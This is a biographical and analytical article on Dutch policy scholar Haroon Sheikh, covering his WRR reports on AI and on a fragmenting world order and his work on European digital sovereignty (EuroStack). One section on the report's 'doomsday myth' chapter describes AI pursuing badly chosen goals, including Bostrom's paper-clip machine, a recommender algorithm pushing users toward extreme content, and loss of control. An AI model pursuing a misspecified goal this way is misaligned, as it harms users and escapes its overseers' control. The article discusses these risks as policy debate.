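# Haroon Sheikh: career and work on technology and AI policy

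## What did Haroon Sheikh study, and how did that lead to AI policy?

Haroon Sheikh is a Dutch philosopher and political scientist who works on new technology and the balance of power between countries. Sheikh's two main posts are senior research fellow at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) and endowed professor at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. The WRR is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. An endowed professor in the Netherlands holds a special appointment, usually part-time and often with outside funding. Sheikh co-wrote the WRR's 2021 report on artificial intelligence (AI). The official biographies mention no training in computer science. Sheikh came to the report from political philosophy, by way of an investment firm and a think tank.

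### The WRR and its staff

The Dutch government set up the WRR in 1972 under a provisional decree, and parliament made it permanent four years later. The founding act, published in Staatsblad (1976), the official gazette of Dutch laws, requires the council to supply scientifically grounded information on developments that could affect society in the longer term, point out contradictions and likely bottlenecks in good time, and set out policy alternatives. One of its first projects was a general survey of the country's future, published in 1976. The WRR says the survey fell short of its ambitions, largely because of problems with forecasting, and the council turned to smaller studies of particular problems.

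The council is organisationally part of the prime minister's ministry but decides for itself what to study and when to publish, according to the WRR's *About us*. It first discusses its work programme with the prime minister. The government may also ask for advice, but the council has no formal duty to accept these requests. The government must respond to every report within three months, a term that the WRR's *Independent position* traces to the founding act. The government can reject the report's advice in its response, which goes to parliament as a public memorandum.

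The WRR has a council and an academic staff. The council's eight members are all professors at Dutch universities, and are appointed for five years with the possibility of a second term. The staff are civil servants, some of whom also hold university posts. Sheikh belongs to the staff, and appears among the research fellows in *Office*, the WRR's list of employees. Sheikh is also a professor, as council members must be, but that title comes from the chair at VU.

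Members and staff write the reports together. A council member chairs each project team, and the WRR calls itself a "writing council" because its members help with the drafting. The team interviews outside experts from universities and from practice. Staff and council meetings, held every two weeks, discuss chapters and drafts. According to the WRR's statement on its scientific integrity (2017), outside specialists also review the draft for scientific quality, and the council adopts the final text. The members are collectively responsible for it. A research fellow can therefore draft much of a report without deciding its final wording, so readers can't tell whether a particular sentence is Sheikh's alone.

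### Leiden, Oxford and a doctorate on tradition

Sheikh studied public administration, political science and philosophy in Leiden and Oxford, according to the WRR's biography, which doesn't specify which subjects he studied where. The official biographies list no economics degree. His work in economics consists of investment research and a teaching post in VU's philosophy, politics and economics programme.

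Sheikh's doctorate was in philosophy, on the influence of ancient traditions on modern societies, and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk was one of the supervisors. An author biography on the Goodreads page for *Embedding Technopolis, turning Modernity into a Home* gives the dissertation's title as "Embedding Technopolis", though Goodreads, a readers' website, is a weak source for this. The biography treats the dissertation as finished and a book of early 2016 as forthcoming, so Sheikh had written the dissertation by then. Neither the WRR's biography nor VU's profile gives the year of the degree or the university that awarded it. My guess is VU, because Sheikh was already teaching philosophy there at the time.

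In August 2017 the Amsterdam publisher Boom published a 400-page book in English with the same title. VU's research catalogue lists *Embedding Technopolis* (2017) as a professional book, not a thesis. Its title and subject match the dissertation's, so it is most likely a version for a wider public. How much Sheikh rewrote is unclear.

In *Embedding Technopolis*, Sheikh (2017) argues that ancient traditions persist in the modern world and thrive in symbiosis with it. This contradicts a common view, dominant in the West after 1989, that traditions fade as societies modernise, and that countries become more alike and more Western as they grow richer. Sheikh's cases are state-led capitalism in East Asia, democracy in India and industry in Germany.

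In Sheikh's account, the state's leading role in East Asian economies carries older traditions into the industrial economy, and the old and new parts sustain each other. If modern societies converged, state steering would instead be a passing stage, and growth should eventually loosen the state's control. One objection is that governments in late-industrialising countries had reasons to steer investment that were unrelated to ancient tradition, such as a shortage of private capital. Tradition is a more convincing explanation where the manner of steering differs between cultures than where any poor country trying to industrialise quickly would have done the same.

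Sheikh calls the method of *Embedding Technopolis* "psychopolitics", which Boom describes as a way to analyse "the logic of how societies deal with modernization". The term seems to mean asking how a people experiences modernisation, perhaps as a liberation or an intrusion, and then interpreting its politics in that light. Boom's examples are the rediscoveries of Ottomanism in Turkey, Eurasianism in Russia and Confucianism in China, at a time when communities around the world were putting up real and symbolic walls against the "global village".

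Sheikh gave some explanation of this interest in an interview with de Jong (2023), *The West will have to run to keep up*, recalling that students in those years learned that "the West had philosophy and the East had religion". Teachers covered Eastern thought only at a basic level and did not count it as full philosophy. Sheikh had grown up between several cultures, among people with completely different ideas about the world, and told de Jong that trying to find a way through those ideas led to philosophy. That history fits well with a dissertation that treats non-Western traditions as working parts of modern life rather than remnants.

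### From emerging markets to a think tank

Outside the university, Sheikh worked as a principal researcher on emerging markets for Cyrte and Dasym, which the WRR's biography lists separately but which are two names for the same investment firm. According to *Dasym Investment Strategies*, an entry in Dealmaker's Dutch database of company deals, the firm was founded in 2000 as Talpa Capital, the family office of a media entrepreneur, and was renamed Cyrte in 2006 and Dasym in 2013. If Sheikh worked there under both later names, he started no later than 2013. The firm had long invested in telecoms, media and technology.

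The work at Dasym was closely related to Sheikh's doctorate. An investor in China or India can gain or lose money depending on whether those countries adopt Western institutions or keep their own, which is the question the dissertation addresses. The job also made technology part of Sheikh's daily work. The Goodreads biography, written before early 2016, already describes Sheikh's research at Dasym as covering the impact of technology and changing global relations, and Sheikh has worked on both subjects ever since.

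Yet technology is marginal in Sheikh's book from that time, *De opkomst van het Oosten* ("The Rise of the East"), published in Dutch in 2016. Its chapters move eastward from Germany through Eastern Europe, Russia, Turkey and Iran to China. Sheikh argues that the era of easy globalisation is over, as is a five-century Atlantic age. He describes the world order of the 1980s and 1990s as a response to the problems of the 1970s, including unemployment, inflation and an overburdened welfare state. That order rested on assumptions that no longer matched events. Russia had grown much richer but had moved further from Western values. China was the one large country that had kept growing since the financial crisis, which cast doubt on the belief that democracy is the best form of government. Another assumption was that new technology spreads democracy, because the free flow of information undermines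 authoritarian rule.

According to the introduction, nobody can forecast what will replace this order, so Sheikh instead identifies the areas where change is likely and the direction, or "vector", of change in each. He thinks that the state and society will probably gain strength against the market, that no single ideology will dominate, and that regional models such as China's state-led capitalism will gain legitimacy. He calls this "multiple modernities", a phrase from the sociologist Samuel Eisenstadt, and the idea is close to the thesis of *Embedding Technopolis*.

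Sheikh also lists digital technology as a vector and gives it one paragraph. He observes that the field is becoming political after a period of free development. Governments worry about the power of mostly American companies, commercial interests are reaching into people's health and sense of identity, and the revelations about the NSA, the American intelligence agency, had shown how useful the technology is to states that spy on citizens. He writes that it will be an open question in the coming order who owns the internet and what kind of thing it is. He doesn't explore the effects of digital technology further because that would lead far beyond the study.

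In the introduction, Sheikh also proposes to suspend judgement and show what is reasonable in mutually exclusive positions, or, as he puts it using a phrase from Nietzsche, to look at the world with as many eyes as possible. This is useful in a book about Russia, Turkey and Iran. But the reader learns more about why each side thinks as it does than about which side is right, which is a limitation for policy advisers because they eventually have to make a recommendation.

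From 2015 to 2018 Sheikh headed FreedomLab, a think tank on new technology and shifts in world power. Dasym founded it in 2003 as a research department, and according to FreedomLab's *About Us*, it became a more outward-facing think tank in 2014. This history probably explains why Boom introduced Sheikh in 2017 as head of research at Dasym and did not mention FreedomLab, since the two titles seem to describe much the same job.

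FreedomLab's main method was scenario thinking, in which researchers work out several possible futures instead of a single forecast and ask what a client would do in each. The client list in FreedomLab's *We unlock society's potential by imagining futures* includes the airline KLM, the supermarket chain Albert Heijn, the WRR, and the Dutch ministries of defence, foreign affairs, economic affairs and the interior. The list has no dates, so it doesn't establish whether the WRR knew FreedomLab's work before it hired Sheikh. His move between the two organisations was a small one, since both study long-term change and advise the Dutch state. He started at the WRR on 1 October 2018, according to the list of outside posts on his VU Amsterdam profile page, *prof. dr. Haroon Sheikh*.

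### The horseless carriage

A year later, the subject that Sheikh had set aside in 2016 was central to an interview he gave to a magazine of the accounting firm KPMG. In the November 2019 interview, *Bestuurder, ken je beperkingen* ("Director, know your limits") (Leers, 2019), he compared digitalisation with the rise of the car.

Sheikh thinks people should look *through* a new technology, as they would through a pair of glasses. He thinks they make a mistake when they treat it as an object outside themselves and ask whether they are for or against it. Glasses change how the eyes work, but more importantly, they bring the wearer into a new "space" with new possibilities. A society that enters such a space has no norms for it yet, so Sheikh thinks it should ask what kind of space the technology opens and how to make that space as humane as possible.

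For example, people first called the car a "horseless carriage" and expected to use it as they had used carriages, so they did not foresee the upheaval it would cause. Sheikh sees the same error when people describe the self-driving car as an ordinary car without a driver, and when companies add a digital layer to their existing processes but otherwise carry on as before.

Sheikh also thinks a society should not simply embrace a technology, as people were commonly advised to do with digitalisation in 2019. If people had simply embraced the car, the result would have been widespread accidents and damaged health. Instead, society made the new space created by cars its own through rules and institutions such as driving licences, speed limits, number plates and yearly inspections. Sheikh told Leers that digitalisation also needs rules and institutions.

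Sheikh extends the comparison to market power. New technologies have nearly always brought giant companies with them, and Sheikh compares the technology firms of 2019 to General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. According to Sheikh, General Motors bought up all the tram lines to bankrupt them and force people into cars. Historians dispute how much those purchases contributed to the end of the American tram, but the point about concentration does not depend on it. Political parties were looking for ways to break up the large monopolies or regulate them differently, which Sheikh called a necessary step.

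The analogy is a good argument for having rules, but it helps less in deciding which rules to make, or when. Countries wrote much of their traffic law after years of experience with cars and road deaths, whereas Sheikh also thinks nobody yet knows how digital technology will change society. Sheikh partly acknowledges this difficulty when advising company directors to experiment with a reality they do not know while also making long-term decisions. Sheikh calls these opposing dynamics but does not reconcile them.

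The interview touches on AI only through examples, the self-driving car and a military drone project that Google dropped after its employees protested. But the idea of a society making a technology its own is very close to what the WRR's AI report two years later called embedding, the process by which a society and a new technology adapt to each other. Sheikh had already used the word in the title of the 2017 book, where it concerned tradition and modernity. By the time of the 2019 interview, Sheikh had spent thirteen months at the council, where all staff see drafts, so it is hard to tell whether Sheikh brought the car comparison along or picked it up there.

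## What did Sheikh's AI report for the Dutch government say, and what came of it?

The state secretary for economic affairs asked the WRR for its report on AI on 11 June 2018, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021). Sheikh did not join the WRR's staff until that October. Thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries wanted the advice, according to oncologie.nu's *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI*. They asked how AI could affect public values and how to fit it into Dutch society. The cabinet also wanted to know whether its existing policy instruments were good enough.

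The WRR delivered its answer on 5 November 2021. *Opgave AI* (roughly "The AI Task") presents it as advice from the whole council (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021). Corien Prins, a law professor, chaired the council, and Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers coordinated the project. Another council member and two more staff members co-wrote the report, so the ideas are not Sheikh's alone.

The English version, *Mission AI*, came out in 2023. In it, Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers explain that they adapted the text for foreign readers but did not update it. They had interviewed more than 170 experts, including people from the Dutch police, the data protection authority, Microsoft and Google Brain. ChatGPT appeared between the two editions, so the English book was already out of date when it was published. It opens with an essay that GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, supposedly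 wrote for *The Guardian* in 2020.

### Why the WRR compares AI to electricity

The argument starts from the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in 1992. Such a technology meets three criteria: it spreads through many sectors and products, it keeps getting better and cheaper, and it sets off complementary innovations, which raise productivity across the economy. Electricity meets all three, unlike a lawnmower, which meets none.

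Sheikh and colleagues find that AI qualifies. By 2021 it met the first two criteria, since it was already used in farming, medicine and finance and was improving quickly. On the third, they admit that AI was too young for anyone to demonstrate the effect conclusively, so they rely on forecasts from consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC.

They still prefer their own term, "system technology". Economists mostly try to measure how such technologies affect growth, whereas the WRR is concerned with qualitative changes in how people live. The word "system" also has two meanings here. AI depends on a larger system of data and hardware, just as electricity depends on generators and cables, and both change the systems of society, such as factories and hospitals.

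Sheikh and colleagues draw lessons from the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. Embedding a technology often takes decades, and nobody can predict the result. People once expected cars to make cities cleaner, since horses left the streets full of dung. Because of this unpredictability, and because a system technology can affect all public values, they think it dangerous to reduce AI's impact to a fixed list of them. They also reject the idea that regulation holds a technology back, since seat belts and vehicle inspections made people more willing to drive. Sheikh had made a similar argument about the car in 2019.

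### The five tasks

The WRR gives government and society five tasks, each with a central question and two recommendations.

| Task | Question | Recommendations to the Dutch government |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What are we talking about? | Make learning about AI an explicit goal of government. Build public "AI literacy", starting with registers of the algorithms that government uses. |
| Contextualisation | How will it work? | Choose a national "AI identity", meaning the fields on which to concentrate. Train and certify people who work with AI. |
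| Engagement | Who should be involved? | Help civil society groups build up their knowledge of AI. Set up feedback between developers, users and the people affected. |
| Regulation | What rules are needed? | Draw up a broad legislative agenda for the digital environment. Use the law to steer surveillance, dependence on private companies and the concentration of power. |
| Positioning | How do we relate to other countries? | Practise "AI diplomacy", above all within the EU. Build the knowledge needed for defence, including against information warfare. |

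The history of electricity illustrates all five. Demystification means replacing unrealistic hopes and fears with knowledge. In 1917 General Electric advertised its appliances as "electric servants" that worked without complaint. Some of the public's fear of electricity came from a commercial rivalry. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, had earlier experimented on a dog to show that a rival's alternating current could kill, and campaigned for its use in the electric chair.

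Contextualisation means creating surroundings in which a technology can function. Households, for example, were slow to adopt electricity, partly because candles and gas lamps were easier to use for lighting. Appliances such as the electric iron gave them a better reason to switch. Factories had to reorganise before they could use electricity well, and productivity across the economy took years to rise.

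Engagement means involving the people a technology affects, since large companies and governments usually get it first. In October 1889, a worker named John Feeks died on a cable in New York, and his body hung there for 45 minutes, smoking and sparking. The newspapers turned on the power companies. A major inquiry followed, and new forms of governance gave city authorities more control.

Regulation includes laws, professional norms and technical standards. The WRR's advice on it has to deal with the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a government knows too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time it knows enough, powerful interests have grown up around it. With electricity, for example, General Electric and Westinghouse came to dominate the American market, and in 1903 General Electric and the German firm AEG agreed to divide up world markets. Later the American government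 made power companies serve rural areas where they saw little profit. Sheikh and colleagues suggest starting with flexible instruments and tightening them as knowledge grows. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle when to tighten them, which is the hard part of the dilemma.

Positioning concerns a country's competitiveness and security relative to other countries. Britain enlisted Guglielmo Marconi to build an "imperial chain" of wireless telegraph stations, hoping for an unassailable lead. The United States set out to build a rival network, and France and Germany built their own stations. The WRR concludes that countries do better by cooperating than by trying to own a system technology.

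### Small projects and a coordination centre

The WRR's advice on learning responds to two habits it saw in the Dutch government. One was adopting technology too eagerly. Early in the pandemic, the government announced a coronavirus tracing app and held a competition to build it, but no entrant met the conditions. The other was avoiding algorithms after a scandal. The tax authority had used them to look for childcare benefit fraud, and thousands of parents were wrongly accused. The WRR wanted smaller projects, short evaluation cycles and explicit room for mistakes.

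The report also proposes an "AI licence" and a national AI identity. The licence would apply only to people who actively work with AI or are responsible for its use, just as electricians need a certificate but people who switch on a lamp do not. The national AI identity could include farming and logistics, where the Netherlands is strong, and healthcare, where the state has a particular responsibility.

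In its final recommendation, the WRR responded to the cabinet's question about its instruments by proposing a "policy infrastructure", beginning with a coordination centre for AI. The centre would bring government bodies together, help carry out the other recommendations and publish a yearly monitor for parliament to review. It would have no power to make policy, at least at first, so the WRR also asked for a ministerial subcommittee to give it political backing. The WRR thought it too early for a ministry of AI or a single algorithm regulator. Such a regulator would need thorough knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and defence, and might duplicate the work of existing bodies.

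### What the government did with the advice

The Dutch AI Coalition, a public-private partnership, supported the report. The government had three months to respond but did not give a substantive reply until 7 October 2022, eleven months after the report. The cabinet had fallen over the benefits scandal, and in December 2021 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy left the reply to the next cabinet, partly because of the report's size and complexity.

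The cabinet described the study as very valuable for policy in its covering letter, and endorsed the advice on learning about AI in its point-by-point response. The economics ministry's memo on the reply, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie'* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2022), records that the cabinet agreed that AI is a system technology. But the cabinet chose not to create a new ministerial subcommittee, which was the political half of the infrastructure the report had proposed.

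In January 2023 a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, debated the response. A speaker for the PVV, a right-wing opposition party, called it one big evasive manoeuvre, defensive in tone and unwilling to change course. Two months later, in the Tweede Kamer, the party backed the WRR's call and urged quick action. Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga then took up the proposal for a coordination centre in their motion, *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023). An opposition party has its own reasons to call a government slow, but Sheikh also complained in 2023 that the government had not taken up the advice.

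Sheikh had a point about the policy infrastructure. The government did act elsewhere, though often for reasons other than the WRR's advice. It opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, as the WRR had advised, but parliament had already adopted a motion for one in January 2021, prompted by the inquiry into the benefits scandal. The data protection authority began to coordinate the supervision of algorithms in January 2023, which covers a small part of what the WRR had in mind. In January 2024, after another motion in parliament, three ministries presented a government-wide vision on generative AI, which produces text and images, with Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* (2024).

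By 2025 the government's language on power and dependence had moved closer to the WRR's. The cabinet described AI as a focal point of the geopolitical struggle and wanted Europe to be able to protect public interests through its own choices. Sheikh and Prins (2025) wrote *Digitale strategische autonomie*, a factsheet on the same subject for parliament's digital affairs committee. That December the cabinet responded to another advisory council in *Kamerbrief inzake kabinetsreactie AIV advies op AI kunstmatige intelligentie in het buitenland* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025), endorsing a recommendation to stop large technology companies from gathering more power while helping smaller European firms to innovate. The WRR had recommended much the same in 2021, but so had others, which makes its influence hard to isolate. Sheikh's complaint was fair about institutions in 2023 but would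 be too harsh as a verdict on everything since.

### Doomsday as a myth

The chapter on demystification discusses eight myths. Some are about how AI works, such as the idea that it is neutral. Others are general Silicon Valley ideas, such as that the state should regulate technology as little as possible. Two are about the future: that AI will soon equal humans, and that a malign AI could turn against them.

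Sheikh and colleagues argue that demonstrations mislead people about human-level AI. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but nearly 95 per cent of the answers in that quiz are titles of Wikipedia pages, and a cancer centre in Texas later dropped the system after it made unsafe recommendations. They call all existing AI "narrow" and say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the full range of intellectual skills, is "far beyond the reach of current methods". They don't call AGI impossible, and they agree with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that it is odd to work towards it while trusting that it won't arrive, like building a train heading for a cliff and trusting that the fuel will run out first.

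The report argues that greater intelligence wouldn't give machines the lust for power or fear of death they have in films. It quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who finds the idea of malign AI about as sensible as worrying that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will one day seize our cattle. But it accepts that a capable machine could do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that wipes out humanity to make more paper clips. It considers this a greater danger than a machine with evil plans.

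But the paper-clip machine has no malice either, so the chapter refutes the film version of doom and leaves the academic version largely standing. The WRR sets the academic version aside because it considers AGI "only a very distant prospect" and says that dwelling on it distracts from real threats. The list of people interviewed includes neither Russell nor Bostrom. In the concluding chapter, the WRR drops its earlier concessions and calls the idea that AI could surpass all human abilities and turn against humanity a myth. None of the recommendations deals with losing control of an AI system.

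Sheikh took the same position in a 2023 lecture against "sci-fi scenarios". That year an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models. In its written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2023) about the letter, the government cited *Opgave AI*, favoured a learning approach and said it would tackle the known risks first of all through regulation. Sheikh has since served on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, which does treat loss of control as a risk.

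The claim that it is "a very distant prospect" would be hard to defend today. A single AI model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject, so "narrow" no longer describes it.

Sheikh and colleagues also expected fast progress on predictable, well-defined problems and much slower progress on open-ended ones, and this part of the chapter is easier to defend. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it has no comparable way to check a policy recommendation. They also expected people to go on writing advisory reports like the WRR's, a prediction that was safer in 2021 than it is now that language models can draft long documents.

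Badly chosen goals can also do harm long before AGI. The chapter itself retells Russell's example of a social media algorithm built to earn as much advertising revenue as possible. The algorithm unintentionally pushed users towards more extreme content, because people with extreme views have more predictable preferences. The feedback between developers and users that the WRR proposed might catch a case like this, but it would help less with a system that does its damage before anyone can report back.

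Some writers still defend the dismissal. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* answers a call for a treaty banning superintelligence by arguing that runaway machines are a staple of science fiction and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The point about science fiction is a fair warning about where people's intuitions come from, but it isn't evidence about what AI companies will build. And treaties can cover weapons that nobody has built yet.

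### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

The historical analogy has its own weakness, because the five tasks come from technologies, such as electricity, that people always operated. A task list drawn from that history is likely to miss problems that arise only when the technology acts by itself. *Mission AI* does describe technologies that direct other technologies without a human in between, such as a self-driving car whose control system applies the brake, and it notes that this raises questions about responsibility.

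The category is also loosely defined. By one count, 28 general-purpose technologies appear in the literature, while other scholars accept only a few. Sheikh and his colleagues avoid the dispute by not classifying technologies strictly, but this also makes it harder to show that they have put AI in the wrong group.

In its defence, the WRR says that history need not repeat itself, and it also studies technologies that met lasting resistance, such as genetically modified crops and nuclear power. It has good precedents for slow embedding, such as barcode scanners, which first appeared in the mid-1970s. Organisations needed another 30 years to make the changes that general use required. The WRR was mostly writing about how far society has absorbed AI, which is a separate question from what AI can do.

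The disagreement matters most for how quickly governments need to make policy. If institutions have decades to adapt, a government can learn as it goes, as the Dutch did with cars, introducing an urban speed limit only in 1957. But if AI changes substantially within months, the government may be making rules for a version people no longer use. The cabinet sent its reply to *Opgave AI* to parliament on 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

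## What has Sheikh done as professor, adviser and writer on technology and world politics?

Since the WRR set five tasks for AI, Sheikh has worked mostly on one of them, positioning, which concerns a country's place among rival powers. Sheikh has done this work through a chair at VU, a second large WRR report and EuroStack, a proposal for digital infrastructure under European control.

### The chair at VU

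Sheikh's chair is in Strategic Governance of Global Technologies. Sheikh was already a professor when *Opgave AI* came out in November 2021, but neither the VU Amsterdam staff profile nor the university's list of philosophy staff gives the chair's starting date or funder. The funder is worth knowing because Sheikh advises the government on the same subject.

Sheikh appears to still hold both main posts in late 2026. VU Amsterdam's *Staff Philosophy Department* still listed the chair in mid-November, under the programme in philosophy, politics and economics. The WRR profile still described Sheikh as a senior research fellow in May, and there is no sign of a departure since. Sheikh also teaches in a programme on the philosophy of culture and governance, according to ONE Conference's speaker biography, *Haroon Sheikh*.

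Sheikh's research is partly about how people from different backgrounds see the same event. In 2023, Sheikh gave de Jong the example of the war in Ukraine. Many Europeans were surprised that India would not support sanctions against Russia, because they assumed that a fellow democracy shared their view of the world. In India, Sheikh said, people openly dismissed the Western effort as colonialists imposing their will again. The year before, Sheikh and a group of students had worked on a Chinese philosopher's book about the political concept of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"). The philosopher tries to explain why Chinese philosophy differs so much from Greek. These topics are close to the subject of Sheikh's doctorate, which was from VU, according to Digital Society Conference's *Haroon Sheikh* (2025).

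### The Netherlands in a fragmenting world order

In July 2024 the WRR gave the government a report on the country's place in the world. Sheikh coordinated the project, and Mathieu Segers and Corien Prins led the project group, according to the preface. Segers, a council member, died before publication. Seven people wrote the text, and the advice is again that of the whole council.

*Nederland in een fragmenterende wereldorde* (Prins, Segers and colleagues, 2024) sorts Dutch interests into three groups, the "3Ws": *weerbaarheid* (resilience, including security), *welvaart* (prosperity) and *waarden* (values such as democracy and the rule of law). For years after the Cold War, the country could pursue all three at once. When Eastern European countries joined the EU, for example, the continent became safer, richer and more democratic. The WRR thinks this period is over and that a gain in one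 will now more often mean a loss in another.

The report counts five great powers of very different kinds: the United States, China, India, Russia and the EU. It rejects the popular idea of a new Cold War between an American and a Chinese camp. Russia is dangerous but has a fairly small economy, while the EU is strong in trade, technology and standards but weak militarily. Many middle-sized powers deal with several of the five instead of joining a camp. Worldviews are diverging too. Policymakers in Russia, China, Turkey and Iran want their countries to regain a rank they once held, and anti-colonial thinking is gaining influence. Much of this is familiar from *De opkomst van het Oosten*.

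The report discusses technology as one of the "arenas" in which states exercise power. Governments now treat activities that used to be purely commercial or social as matters of security. Examples include chips, AI, biotechnology and the infrastructure for trade, data and money. The Netherlands has a key position in chips through ASML, which makes the machines that chip factories need. This gives the country some influence but can also make it a target. Even the cranes in the port of Rotterdam have raised worries about surveillance. In many arenas the strongest players are huge companies rather than states.

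The WRR's three main recommendations are to make the Netherlands "geopolitically robust", to rethink its role in international cooperation and to involve the whole of society. It wants deeper expertise across all ministries, perhaps with a planning bureau for security. It also proposes reserves of oil, raw materials and food, more spending on cybersecurity, and a law requiring defence spending of at least 2 per cent of national income. Within the EU, the Netherlands would have to give up some of the economic openness it prefers. It could also form partnerships with other innovative, open economies that have larger and stronger neighbours. Companies would agree in advance to lend their skills and equipment in a crisis. The WRR also warns against treating everything as a security issue.

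The cabinet called the analysis apt in Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport Nederland in een fragmenterende wereldorde* (2025). The WRR also took the report on a "Geo Tour" of ministries and other organisations, according to IO+'s *Netherlands must find a new position in crumbling world order*. The advice on defence soon became outdated. By the time the English edition came out in September 2025, NATO members had decided to raise their defence budgets to 5 per cent, which WRR's *Navigating a Fragmenting World Order* (2025) attributes to considerable pressure. Sheikh and a co-author, Ruth Mampuys, presented that edition in Brussels, according to WRR's *Book presentation Navigating a Fragmenting World Order* (2025).

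In *Quality infrastructure in a fragmenting world order*, an interview with the Dutch accreditation council (RvA), Sheikh gave examples of the trade-offs. Europe would have to invest its own money to depend less on American technology, and data centres for AI can make climate goals harder to meet. Sheikh also described technical standards as a form of power. A standard for smart cameras, for example, determines which data they store, and if one country's standard becomes the global norm, its companies have a lasting advantage. China is openly trying to lead the international bodies that set such standards. Sheikh considers Europe's decades of experience in reconciling national standards a strategic asset.

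In the same interview, Sheikh said that the WRR provides "a framework for thinking" and leaves political choices to politicians. For example, a minister can use the framework to see what is at stake in deciding whether a data centre is worth its emissions, but still has to make the decision.

### The case for digital sovereignty

Sheikh makes firmer recommendations about digital sovereignty, the ability of a state, or of Europe, to control the digital technology it depends on. In *De geopolitiek van digitalisering*, a June 2025 lecture on EuroStack, he divides the history of digitalisation into three phases. People first associated it with economic opportunity and political freedom, then became aware of the harm it did to society. The current phase is about sovereignty.

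Most of Sheikh's reasons for urgency concerned the United States. At a summit in Paris in early 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance had said that the United States would keep its lead in AI and would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. President Trump had called European fines on Apple, Alphabet and Meta a form of taxation. According to the lecture, Europe imports 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure. Sheikh called the picture bad but not hopeless.

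The lecture describes a "vertical world order". Digital technology forms a stack in which each layer depends on those below it, so a country can be strong in one layer and still rely on foreign suppliers for the others. Sheikh had set out a layered approach to European digital sovereignty in the journal *Digital Society* in 2022. Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025), in *EuroStack*, cite that article for their own stack model. Their study, for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, lists Sheikh as one of ten contributing experts. Sheikh therefore helped to provide its framework but was not a lead author. The stack has seven layers, from the bottom up:

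| Layer | What it contains | Proposed European component |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Rare earths, energy, skilled labour | None named |
| Chips | Processors and memory | EuroChips: new factories and designs, partly based on an open standard |
| Networks | Cell towers, fibre-optic and undersea cables | EuroConnect: secure connections across borders |
| Connected devices | Phones, laptops, sensors | SmartEurope IoT: devices that work together |
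| Cloud | Data storage and computing power | SovereignCloud: decentralised services under European jurisdiction |
| Software | Operating systems and applications | EuroOS: includes a digital identity wallet and the digital euro |
| Data and AI | Data processing and AI models | DataCommons and SovereignAI: shared data, and AI as a service |

Sheikh draws on recent successes in AI to argue for treating the layers together. In their March 2025 factsheet for parliament, Sheikh and Prins mention the American data-centre project Stargate and two Chinese AI systems, DeepSeek and Manus. They conclude that success depends heavily on combining AI with cloud services, chips, raw materials and networks. DeepSeek is an awkward example because it trained its models on American-designed chips. A company can evidently do well in one layer without its country controlling the rest, as long as it can still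 get what it needs from abroad.

The factsheet is more careful than the lecture about what sovereignty, or "autonomy", would mean. The parliamentary committee had asked how to measure it for AI. Sheikh and Prins reply that there are at least five things it could measure:

- whether Dutch or European companies are competitive, as market share would indicate;
- whether others depend on them, as chipmakers do on ASML;
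- whether governments and non-profit bodies can offer public alternatives, competitive or not;
- whether laws and standards give Europe a grip on technology from elsewhere;
- whether a foreign actor could disrupt the technology.

A country can do well on one measure and badly on another. ASML leads its market worldwide, but losing American components or Chinese raw materials could disrupt it. Sheikh and Prins therefore advise parliament to choose a definition that suits each goal and decide which dependencies it can accept. They also distinguish autonomy *in* AI from autonomy *with* AI, which would let Dutch farming, logistics and healthcare innovate with AI without depending on dominant foreign suppliers.

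When de Jong asked in 2023 whether Europe could compete with China without sacrificing privacy, Sheikh said that innovation and values were perfectly compatible. Sheikh blamed Europe's lag on the scale of its ambitions and a lack of strategy, planning and capital, and said privacy had become an excuse. Sheikh added that people in China and the United States worry about ethics too. In the 2025 lecture, the complaint that legislation hinders innovation appears only in quotation marks, and Sheikh lists just two serious constraints, political unity and public finances. But Europe could be both short of capital and held back by its rules, and Sheikh gave de Jong no figures for either.

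Sheikh's remedies in the lecture are high-impact digital services, a European Sovereign Technology Fund, government procurement and partnerships with countries such as South Korea, which wants an AI model trained on its own language and culture. As reasons for hope, he says that Europe has never really tried and that it has achieved greater ideals before, and he quotes the poet Hölderlin's line that where there is danger, rescue also grows. These points are better at encouraging an audience than at showing that the plan would work.

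### Objections to EuroStack

Biometric Update's *EU looks to tech sovereignty with EuroStack amid trade war* reports that EuroStack would need up to €300 billion over ten years, as estimated by its own study. The European Commission's proposed Competitiveness Fund would devote only about €55 billion to digital leadership. CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025) compares the two sums and concludes that the EU must prioritise ruthlessly.

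Supporters reply that they don't intend to replace everything. *Again*, an essay from the industry side of the movement, calls this charge a "bad take" and attributes it to people on the payroll of large technology companies. Even if some critics were paid by these companies, the plan would cost just as much. The critics' impression is also understandable, since the study proposes something for nearly every layer and Sheikh's lecture recommends a "full-stack approach".

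EuroStack is the name of both the study Sheikh contributed to and an industry-led foundation, which started in September 2024 according to HiPEAC's *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control*. The foundation's statements are not necessarily Sheikh's views.

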